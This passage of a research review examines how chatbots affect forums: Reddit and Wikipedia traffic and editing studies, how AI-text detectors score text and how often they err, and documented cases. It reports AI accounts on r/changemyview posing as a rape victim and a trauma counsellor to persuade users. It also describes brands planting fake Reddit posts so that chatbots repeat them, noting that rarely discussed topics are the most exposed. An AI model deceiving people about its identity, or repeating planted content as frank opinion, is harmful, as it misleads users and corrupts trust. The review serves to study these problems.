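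Researchers compared 70,683 general Reddit communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They used 15 August 2024, when Google's AI summaries reached six more countries, as the starting date. Comments in general communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. These increases are nearly equal, so the growth in comments must have come mostly from additional people commenting. The number of new posts did not clearly change.

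Daily comments in the average general community rose from 105.4 to 114.5, while those in the average adult community fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The 12% estimate is the difference between these two changes, 12.6 comments, as a share of 105.4. The decline in adult communities therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated effect. If that decline had causes that did not affect general communities, and general communities would otherwise have stayed level, the effect would be 8.7%.

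The rise is plausible, but its size is uncertain because here, too, the groups may have been drifting apart anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried three placebo dates, but looked at only 30 days on either side of each, which is too short to reveal drift over a year. They also calculated that the result for comments would lose statistical significance if the groups departed from parallel trends by more than 30% of the largest departure seen before the starting date, which leaves little room for error.

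The gain was larger in communities built on opinions and personal experience (about 17.6 extra comments a day) than in communities that mainly provide facts (7.7). Zhang and colleagues reason that a summary can give readers a fact directly but can only point them to a discussion. These figures are absolute counts, so part of the difference could arise because discussion communities were already busier.

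Their data from after August 2025 fit the idea better. That month Google completed the launch of AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. The gain in discussion communities shrank from about 17 comments a day to 4.6, and in factual ones from 7.7 to 4.8. Being able to converse with the search engine seems to have removed much of the reason to visit a discussion, though the data cover only the first four months. The OECD's *Google AI Search Reduces Media Traffic and Revenue, Prompting Publisher Backlash* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists Reddit among the companies losing traffic to Google's summaries. The entry is weak evidence, and a site can lose readers without losing commenters.

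### Wikipedia's readers

Volunteers write Wikipedia and language models are trained on it, so the same loop could affect it even though it isn't a forum. Its records of reading and editing are public, which makes it easier to see whether a loss of readers leads to a loss of contributors.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that people viewed about 8% fewer pages from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic around May and found that it came from bots built to pass as people. The Foundation then recounted the traffic from March onward with a better filter. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, part of the 8% drop comes from the change in filter. Bots view enough pages to distort the counts, with Pew Research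 Center putting their total at more than 88 billion page views in 2025. The Foundation blames AI search and social platforms for the decline, but a total for the whole site can't show how much each contributed.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolated the effect of Google's summaries by comparing different language versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Google made the summaries a standard part of US search in May 2024 but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year, when the study's data end. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

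Across 499,927 pairs of English and German articles, the average English article's monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 in the rest of the year, a drop of 15.7%. The German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. English visits were therefore at 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits at 89.2%, so English articles lost 5.45% relative to German ones (84.3 / 89.2 ≈ 0.945). The comparison with French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. If all of it came from American readers, their visits from search engines fell by about 12–14%.

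Zhang and colleagues cite a loss of about 15% from this research, but the October 2026 revision has the lower figures. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes this way of measuring traffic. However, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment that followed about 1,000 people for two weeks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also found a loss, with the summaries cutting clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

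### Wikipedia's editors

Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content".

Researchers have so far found little sign that ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no evidence that it had changed the number of edits or editors. Page views may have grown less in languages where ChatGPT was available.

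Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, suspected that such totals hide losses on particular subjects. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020, had GPT-3.5 write its own article under each title, and compared the articles that closely resembled GPT-3.5's version with those that didn't. Among articles in their first six months, the similar ones lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others after ChatGPT's release. They also lost about seven edits a month, but this result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. For older articles, the estimated effect on edits was close to zero.

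In Lyu and colleagues' graph, activity hardly changed on the articles ChatGPT could imitate, while the other articles gained views and edits. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a greater decline in the first group. The difference could still mean that people used ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, if all the articles would otherwise have gained. But GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly probably include many about recent news. A busy year for news could have produced the same difference.

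Both studies of editing cover only about the first year of ChatGPT, and Lyu and colleagues note that contributors may react more slowly than readers. AI could also affect editing in ways unrelated to lost readers. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research in which language models made it easier for new editors to start while raising the standard expected of them. The number of editors could stay level even if different people were editing.

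### Why some communities held up

Burtch and colleagues attribute Reddit's resilience to "social fabric", the ties between members. In a column for Communications of the ACM, they argue that communities without it are suffering most. But Reddit and Stack Overflow also differ in their rules and moderation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of social ties. Ties are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and Zaki found that posting in the informational communities as a group did not fall, even though people rarely go to communities like r/tax or r/excel for company.

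People may also want another human to recognise what they are going through. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people found the same supportive message less helpful once they knew an AI had written it. This preference would help a grief forum keep its participants even if they were strangers to each other. It may also extend to practical questions, since someone who has fought the same landlord can answer with a kind of authority that a chatbot lacks.

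Privacy would have the opposite effect. People with embarrassing problems may prefer to tell a chatbot, so the most personal communities should lose the most posts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed Reddit discussions of mental health conversations with ChatGPT and found that users valued it as a non-judgmental space and often preferred it to human support. These users were still posting on Reddit, though, so ChatGPT hadn't completely replaced the forum for them.

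According to an early summary of Gao and Hahn's research from the National University of Singapore, which covered 20 communities, posts fell less in health and wellness communities than in the others, while comments fell more. The smaller fall in posts counts against privacy as the main cause. Privacy doesn't explain the larger fall in comments well either, because people giving advice usually have less to hide than people asking for it.

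The support communities that Ibrahim and Zaki studied should be the best test between these ideas, but the results fit either one. Posts there fell by only 1.8%, perhaps because people still wanted another person to hear them. But these communities had typically been gaining 11% a year relative to hobby communities, so ChatGPT might have ended their growth. The placebo estimates range from −17% to +27%, which is too wide to show which explanation is right.

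Traffic from search engines is the remaining possible explanation. It can't explain the first six months, because Google's summaries came later, but it could have contributed to the 24% rise in 2024–25. The evidence is mixed, because that rise was in posts, while Zhang and colleagues found more comments but no clear change in posts. Being cited in the summaries also isn't enough to protect a site's traffic, since Wikipedia lost visits even though the summaries were more likely than standard results to link to it, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reports that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together received 15% of the citations in Google's summaries, compared with 17% of the links in standard results.

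Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefits because it seldom ranks at the top of ordinary search results, so a citation brings it visitors it would not otherwise get. Wikipedia already ranked near the top and had more visits to lose. The type of content probably matters too, since a summary can give a date from an encyclopedia more easily than it can reproduce an argument among forty people. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the Wikipedia study measured visits and the Reddit study measured comments. Reddit could have lost visits from search engines while the people who still came wrote more.

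Following individual accounts would show whether the people who stopped posting had been regulars, and which kinds of questions they stopped asking. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect account histories because their sample includes communities for abuse survivors and people in crisis, and others might use the histories to identify members.

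## How much text on forums and the wider web is machine-written

Some forum posts are synthetic, so post counts alone can't show how much text people still write. Estimates so far put synthetic text at 1–2% of Reddit comments, more than a third of answers on the question-and-answer site Quora, and about a quarter of pages on the wider web. All these figures rely on AI-text detectors, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers used them.

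### How a detector scores a text

Fast-DetectGPT, the detector behind several studies of Reddit, relies on the fact that chatbots tend to choose words that a language model rates as likely, while people choose words for what they want to say (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, *Fast-DetectGPT*, 2023). The detector runs a text through a language model, which needn't be the one that wrote it, to find how probable each word was given the words before it.

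*Glimpse* (2024) gives an example in which the text so far is "President". The model gives "Joe" a probability of 37%, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%. Suppose that 28 other words share the rest, at 1% each. A word drawn at random from this list has an average log-probability of −2.24, with a standard deviation of 1.52. "Joe" has a log-probability of −0.99, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and any of the 1% words is 1.6 below it. The detector adds up these log-probabilities over the whole text:

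score = (actual total − expected total) / standard deviation of the total

In Bao and colleagues' tests, human text scored around 0 and machine text around 3. Text drawn at random from the scoring model's own probabilities would also average 0 by this formula, so the method works only because chatbots favour likely words more strongly than a random draw would.

The formula also explains why detectors need long texts. If each word is on average 0.2 standard deviations above expectation, a 25-word comment scores about 1, which is hard to tell from a human score, while a 225-word comment scores about 3.

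Other detectors, such as those made by the company Pangram, learn from examples labelled as human or synthetic. Both kinds make mistakes. In *DeGenTWeb*, Binoculars, a relative of Fast-DetectGPT, led He and Govindan (2026) to classify a website hosting the Bible as machine-written, probably because language models have seen the Bible so often that they can predict its wording.

Detectors also go out of date. Bao and colleagues reported that their detector caught 80% of ChatGPT's text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, but they tested it on models from 2023. He and Govindan's Binoculars-based method missed every test website they built with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test, half from 2014 and half from a current AI website builder, but using it for the whole study would have cost over 300 times as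 much.

### From flags to a share

Because detectors make errors in both directions, the share of texts they flag is not the share that is synthetic. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of human pages and 80% of AI pages. If it flags 20% of a sample, the true AI share is (20 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 20%, because the false flags and the missed AI pages cancel out. If it flags 8%, the true share is 3 / 75 = 4%, half the flag rate.

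Low shares are much more sensitive to a mistake in the false-positive rate:

| Actual false-positive rate | True share if 20% flagged | True share if 8% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 7% | 17.8% | 1.4% |

An error of two percentage points changes the higher estimate by about a tenth and the lower one by more than half. This makes machine-written text on Reddit hard to measure, because the share of Reddit text that detectors flag is often no higher than a good detector's error rate.

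### Long comments on Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments and posts from 51 large Reddit communities, from January 2022 to December 2024. They report mainly on the comments. They included only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as synthetic only if the detector's estimated probability that it was machine-written was at least 99%.

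By this measure, little of the text was synthetic overall, though the share reached almost 9% in one community in one month. The table compares each type of community's share of the long comments with its share of the flagged ones.

| Type of community | Share of long comments | Share of flagged comments | Highest share flagged in any month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
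| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

The detector never flagged more than 1.3% of a discussion community's long comments in any month. Discussion communities accounted for a larger share of the flags than of the long comments, so the detector must therefore have flagged less than 1% of all long comments.

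La Cava and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is more common in communities for technical knowledge and social support. Their totals fit that conclusion for technical communities but not for support communities, which wrote half of the long comments but received only about a quarter of the detector's flags. The detector flagged very little in two of the support communities, r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth.

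The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is the least trustworthy because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. When the researchers read some of these comments, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to early text generators. It seems at least as likely that bored teenagers wrote it. When someone repeats a phrase, each next word is the one the model rates as most probable, so their text can score like a machine's.

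The 99% threshold lowers the estimate, and La Cava and colleagues say that a 95% threshold would double it. Some of the extra flagged comments would be synthetic and some would be mistakes, but the study doesn't correct for errors, so the number of each is unknown. The length filter probably makes the estimate too high for comments as a whole, because synthetic comments tend to be long. In information-seeking communities, even among comments that passed the filter, the flagged ones averaged 335 words and the others 264. If 1% of long comments were synthetic and no short ones were, the share of all comments would be about 0.24%. But short synthetic comments certainly exist, and this method can't count them.

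With so few flags, false positives could account for many of them. The timing suggests that some are correct, because flags rose in most communities from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The surge lasted until about September 2023, and the level was fairly stable after that. This stability is hard to interpret because Fast-DetectGPT may have missed more machine-written text as models changed. It could barely recognise comments by most of the models that Ibrahim and Zaki tried.

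La Cava and colleagues also found that the flagged comments came from few people, about 2% of active users at the peak. After the initial surge, around 20% of these users' comments were flagged, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people who start using AI come to rely on it. The data support this less strongly than they seem to, because wrong flags could produce similar figures. If the detector flags under 1% of comments, only a small share of users can have a flagged comment. A user with five long comments, one of them wrongly flagged, would also appear to write 20% of their comments with AI. A better test would check whether flags cluster on particular users more than random errors would.

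### Votes for synthetic comments

Readers didn't seem to rate the flagged comments lower than others. La Cava and colleagues compared upvotes minus downvotes for flagged and unflagged comments in 102 cases, each covering one community in one month. They found a consistent difference in only 26, and in 25 of those the flagged comments scored higher. The exception was r/worldnews in June 2023.

The paper lists 24 of the 26 cases. Ten of those are from the relationship advice community and seven are from r/teenagers. The r/teenagers cases begin in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so at least some of them probably compare human comments with other human comments. In the relationship cases, the typical difference was 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every flagged comment outscored every unflagged one. This means a flagged comment would outscore an unflagged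 one about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

That advantage may come from length or timing, because the researchers matched comments only by community and month. It may also come from tone. Flagged comments in support communities expressed more sympathy and appreciation than unflagged ones, and contained fewer facts and fewer comparisons with the writer's own life. If voters reward the sympathetic tone, a company that selects training data by votes won't filter out synthetic comments and may favour them.

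*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite on Medium, a blogging site, where articles its detector classed as human got more likes and comments. But writers with few followers used AI the most, and they would get fewer likes whatever they wrote.

### Quora, and Reddit since 2024

Sun and colleagues trained their own detector, partly on older posts from the sites they studied, and ran it on 2.4 million texts from Reddit, Quora and Medium. The table shows how the share of texts it flagged as machine-written changed from January 2022 to the last month of data, July 2024 for Reddit and October 2024 for Quora and Medium.

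| Site | Flagged at the start | Flagged at the end | False-positive rate in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit comments | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Quora answers | 2.1% | 39.0% | 1.4% |
| Medium articles | 1.8% | 37.0% | 1.8% |

Nearly all the flags at the start, before ChatGPT, are presumably false positives. If the detector catches 98% of synthetic text, roughly its accuracy in tests, the corrected share for Reddit at the end is about 0.8% using the false-positive rate from the tests, or 1.2% using the rate from January 2022. The correction makes almost no difference for Quora.

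Quora's figure matters more for the loop than Medium's because Quora, like Stack Overflow, is a question-and-answer site. It shows that a large site of this kind can fill with synthetic text within two years. The figure may overstate how many answers a chatbot composed, since the researchers trained their detector to label text as synthetic even if a person wrote it and a model polished it. The study doesn't establish why Reddit was so different, but it's plausible that moderators remove synthetic comments there and that users are in the habit of writing short, informal replies.

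Pangram published a newer measurement in 2026. The company asked users of its browser extension to share the AI-detection results for posts they scrolled past over two months, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The sample had about a million items from Reddit, LinkedIn, Medium, X and Substack. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 98% of Reddit replies were human-written, but that standalone posts contained AI text far more often. Across the five sites, a quarter of posts longer than 250 words were AI-generated.

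The 2% of replies is close to what Sun and colleagues' detector flagged two years earlier, but the samples and detectors differ, so the similarity doesn't show that nothing changed. People who install an AI detector may also read different things from everyone else, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject. The gap between posts and replies is more informative because both came from the same users and the same detector. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, Pangram attributes the gap to Reddit's spam rules, which catch accounts that post replies in bulk but miss someone who submits a single generated post. On an advice forum, the posts are questions, so a machine-written post can take up the time of several people who answer it.

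### The wider web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough estimate for the web as a whole. It is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The sample covers 71 snapshots of the archive, from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

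The researchers ranked websites by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from widely linked sites. On the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages had AI text. On the least central ones, which include personal pages and the sites of dog walkers and hair salons, 27.5% did. AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without English. On government and university sites, the figure was about 6%.

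Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody published synthetic text. Their main detector, a free model from Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones from those years, although they had set it to flag only 1% of human text in standard tests. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, which confirms that the free model's flags were mistakes. Without correcting for these mistakes, the researchers would have reported a good deal of AI text on the web before chatbots existed.

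The team had less evidence for the detection rate, because nobody has a labelled collection of current synthetic web pages. They relied on test collections, in which the free detector caught about 72% of fully synthetic text in English and 36% in other languages. The non-English examples came from 2023 models. If the detector catches more of what today's models write in those languages, the true synthetic share in those languages is below 17%. The team also ran Binoculars on pages with English text, but according to their fitted model it flagged AI pages about as often as human ones, so the headline figure depends almost entirely on one detector.

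Other estimates for 2026 range from 10% to 50%, largely because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with AI-generated or AI-edited text, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages that a detector flags | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
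| Graphite | Newly published English articles that are mostly AI-generated | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written prose, among those first archived in 2026 | 21% |

The two Pew figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Most pages in a snapshot are old, so the share written with AI is much higher among new pages than overall. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology, and those pages aren't a random sample.

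*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, averages the results of three commercial detectors over 55,400 articles. The share classed as machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The firm suspects that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI because machine-written articles do badly in search results. A study by He and Govindan found little sign of a penalty in Bing, where the median rank was 12 for mostly machine-written sites and 11 for the rest.

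Graphite's figure can level off while Visokay and colleagues' figure keeps growing. If half of all new pages are synthetic, the synthetic share of all pages will rise towards half as new pages are added. That rise should slow over time, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. The difference may come from other kinds of page, such as business sites and product descriptions, or from faster replacement of old pages.

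Differences in what the studies count don't explain the gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages. Both used the same free detector on the same archive, about a month apart. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 13%, given a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%. Pew set a stricter threshold, as its lower flag rate on pages from before ChatGPT shows. It also scored each page's whole plain text, which usually includes menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with little of it. No one has run both methods on the same pages, so the estimate of "about a quarter" is less certain than its published margin of 22.9–24.4% suggests.

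None of these web figures reliably shows how much forum text is machine-written. Visokay and colleagues point out that Common Crawl misses many social platforms, and that their method scores a comment thread as a single document, even if it mixes human and synthetic replies.

### What the counts leave out

Detectors classify text by its wording, so they can't show whether anyone checked the content. Suppose one member of a forum works out why Larder, the invented software library, deletes data when the clocks change, and asks a chatbot to tidy up the explanation. Another member pastes in a chatbot's answer that recommends a setting Larder doesn't have. Both posts may count as synthetic, though the first adds knowledge that no model had. Detectors vary greatly in how often they flag such mixed texts. Of the essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, the free Pangram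 detector flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. In discussing Graphite's data, Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI.

The synthetic share can also rise without people writing any less. If people publish 100 articles a month and chatbots add another 100, half of the articles are synthetic, but people are writing as much as before. The share is the same if people cut back to 50 articles and chatbots write 50, but in that case human output has halved.

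He and Govindan found some evidence that machine-written text is replacing human writing. They examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14% of them the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the dates were shuffled at random, only 1% showed such a shift. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name throughout while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. Most of these sites are not forums. For forums, post counts and the synthetic share together would give a better answer. On Reddit, the synthetic share of comments is too small to hide a large fall in human comments, unless detectors are missing most of the synthetic ones.

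People may also be picking up phrases from chatbots. If so, detectors will flag more human text than they did before 2022, and estimates corrected using older pages will be too high.

Detectors also wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from communities for autistic people and the rest from general communities with similar personal stories. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autism communities. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the odds were 50% higher.

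The difference is about four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and they couldn't be sure that every flagged post was human. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so the result may not apply to current detectors. Both groups' posts were about equally predictable when measured with a language model, so their data don't support the explanation that autistic people write more predictably.

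Chambers and Kelley also cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which several detectors were more likely to flag text by people writing in English as a second language. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its product showed such a gap only in texts shorter than 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that.

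## Cases of imitation and flooding on real forums

Detectors can estimate how much of a forum's text is synthetic, but they can't show who posted it, why, or how it harmed members. A few well-documented cases provide some of these details. Most were discovered because somebody confessed or left traces, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

### Backdated posts on PhysicsForums

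PhysicsForums has helped students with their homework since the early 2000s. In a reply dated 2007, a member called ravenprp claims to be a large language model. Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*, a blog investigation from early 2025, explains how this happened. The account once belonged to a real engineering student. Its profile listed 74 posts in a copy from 2019 and 2,891 by 2025. Somebody had added the other 2,817 to the forum's database with false dates.

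The bloggers found more of these posts by comparing post numbers with dates. Each new post gets the next number, so a post dated 2007 but numbered like those from 2023 must have entered the database in 2023. They took a random sample of 30,000 posts and excluded those with an innocent explanation, such as posts from an archive of about 150,000 that the site had imported from another forum. From the rest, they estimated that PhysicsForums had 115,000 machine-written posts under the names of at least 110 members. The first appeared in March 2023 and the largest batch in January and February 2024.

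These posts were only 1.6% of the forum's total. But the site had also added machine-written summaries and lists of frequently asked questions to old threads, and when the bloggers included those, they found that people had written only 66% of the words. In a thread about a graphing calculator, the list of questions described spreadsheet functions that don't appear in the manual, and the summary at the top of the page repeated them. Logged-in members apparently couldn't see the lists, so the regulars missed them for a long time. A company's web crawler doesn't normally log in, so it would have collected the lists.

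In *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*, pines-demon told members about the investigation, and one wondered whether to check old posts for a "zombie" double. The site's founder, Bernhardt, then replied in *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, taking sole blame and saying that the aim had been to counter declining engagement. The bot replies were meant for old threads that nobody had answered. Bernhardt had posted them from real accounts that seemed to belong to spammers from a decade earlier, but admitted to being unsure of this, and said that all the AI content was now gone.

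This account doesn't quite fit the evidence. Bernhardt dated the experiments to "the past several months", but the post numbers indicate that the largest batch was posted about a year earlier. The student behind ravenprp had asked questions about circuits and software, which aren't spam.

The case is very strong evidence of contamination because the founder confirmed it and the post numbers were public. It also weakens the common safeguard of using only text dated before 2022, since on PhysicsForums that date did not guarantee that a person wrote the post. A copy of the site saved before March 2023 would be safe, but one saved a year later would not, even though Bernhardt has since cleaned up the original.

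The case is much weaker evidence of crowding out. The forum had been shrinking since about 2012, so the decline led to the synthetic posts, though the posts may have made it worse. One member replied that people don't visit to talk to a robot and that bots would only speed up the forum's death. Another liked the idea of AI answers to neglected questions if the forum's experts checked them.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

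In the Reddit community r/changemyview, people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They award a "delta" to comments that succeed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments there without telling the users or moderators. They informed the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April.

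*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The archive has 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads. In 42.9% of the comments, the supposed author claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers who ran the experiment also used AI to guess the age, gender and politics of the people the accounts replied to.

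The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was too important not to study and that disclosure would have ruined the experiment. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to stop the paper because it considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't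 binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that they didn't follow it. The committee has since promised stricter reviews.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the moderators to school administrators, whom any researcher would ask before studying the pupils. The moderators might have agreed to some version of the study, since they had helped other researchers.

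Horizons also reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing minds, the result that drew the most attention. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the models had better arguments. Someone may be persuaded by a trauma counsellor because of the counsellor's experience, but the AI posing as one had no such experience.

The case shows that imitation can work outside the laboratory, on people who had no reason to look for it. It doesn't show how many members were fooled, since some may have kept their doubts to themselves. The accounts posted only about a dozen comments a day, too few to crowd anyone out, so if they drove members away, it was by weakening trust. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if members no longer believed they were talking to people. The archive doesn't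 show whether it could, because it contains only the AI comments and not what members did afterwards.

The comments could also have contaminated training data. The accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each, so anyone who copied the forum that winter and used deltas to select good human arguments would have included some of the accounts' comments.

### What suspected AI posts cost moderators

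Two r/changemyview moderators had already talked to researchers about AI posts in the summer of 2023, and they weren't very worried. One expected more trolling but thought trolls were easy enough to spot. Both were among 15 volunteer moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023). The title comes from an r/news moderator, who said the moderation team removed the obvious cases and presumably missed many others.

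Moderators describe the most concrete way synthetic posts can crowd people out. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where answers are long and supposed to be well researched, explained that moderators have to read a suspicious answer to the end, and that people can paste in such answers much faster than anyone can assess them. If pasting in an answer takes 30 seconds and judging it takes five minutes, one person doing this for an hour creates ten hours of work for the unpaid moderators.

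Detection software doesn't save moderators much of this work. Six of the moderators pasted suspicious posts into AI-text detectors, but they didn't trust the results enough to act on them alone. The r/WritingPrompts team tried one detector that flagged every poem. A forum can also lose a real member over a wrong accusation, so the r/explainlikeimfive team might watch an account for a while before banning it, one of its moderators said. Ordinary members accuse each other too, and moderators then have to deal with those arguments.

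Members who answer questions lose time in the same way. In *Something really strange is happening to this forum*, a user of the forum for Unreal Engine, a tool for making video games, complains that well-meaning people were answering machine-made questions, including an employee of Epic, the company that makes the software. In *AI generated posts, fake identities and fake journals and references*, Larsson (2025), the administrator of a forum on simulating fluid flow, describes people with no background in the subject who used AI to hold advanced discussions with senior members, often under false academic identities. This wastes the time of the members a specialist forum most needs to keep. According to *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, administrators of another site began checking for AI posts every day after a weekend flood.

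The size of the burden is harder to determine. Lloyd and colleagues recruited moderators whose communities restricted AI content, so they were likely to hear complaints, but only three of the 15 said AI content had increased their workload. Seven said they saw less of it once their community had a rule against it. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said it would have been a top concern in early 2023 but had since calmed down. The interviews are also more than three years old, and the models have improved a lot since.

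The researchers also did not measure whether anybody left. Their closest evidence is from a moderator of r/Eldenring, a video game community, who said that low-effort AI posts discourage people who want to post something of their own. The moderator was in a good position to notice and directly claimed crowding out, but this is one person's impression. A better test would compare how many moderators resigned, and how long it took for questions to be answered, before and after a flood of AI posts.

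### Marketers who write for chatbots

Some fake forum posts are meant mainly to influence chatbots. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that brands are secretly posting on Reddit so that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini will mention them. The makers of both chatbots pay for access to Reddit's discussions. Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most because its users have a reputation for speaking frankly, which also gives brands a reason to fake opinions there.

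Suppose the maker of a rival to Larder, the software library that deleted Ines's data, poses as a happy customer and writes three Reddit posts about switching from Larder. If somebody then asks a chatbot which library to use and it searches Reddit, it can repeat the advertisement that same day, without any new training. If 300 other people have written about the two libraries, the planted posts are 1% of the discussion, but if only three have, they are half of it. The most exposed subjects are therefore the rarely discussed ones in the tail, where a forum's knowledge is hardest to find elsewhere.

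Covert advertising on forums is much older than chatbots, and a person can write it as easily as a model can. In 2023, the r/CryptoCurrency moderator described promoters who used AI to write advertisements that looked like a member's own research. Since then, the potential audience for such a post has grown to include people who never open Reddit.

There is less evidence on how often planted recommendations change chatbots' answers. Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), so people are trying hard to manipulate what gets seen. But that total doesn't separate votes meant to sway chatbots from votes meant to sway other readers, and it doesn't show how many planted recommendations chatbots repeat. Researchers could find out by collecting posts known to be planted and checking whether chatbots'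 answers about the products changed after the posts went up.

### Digg's two-month return

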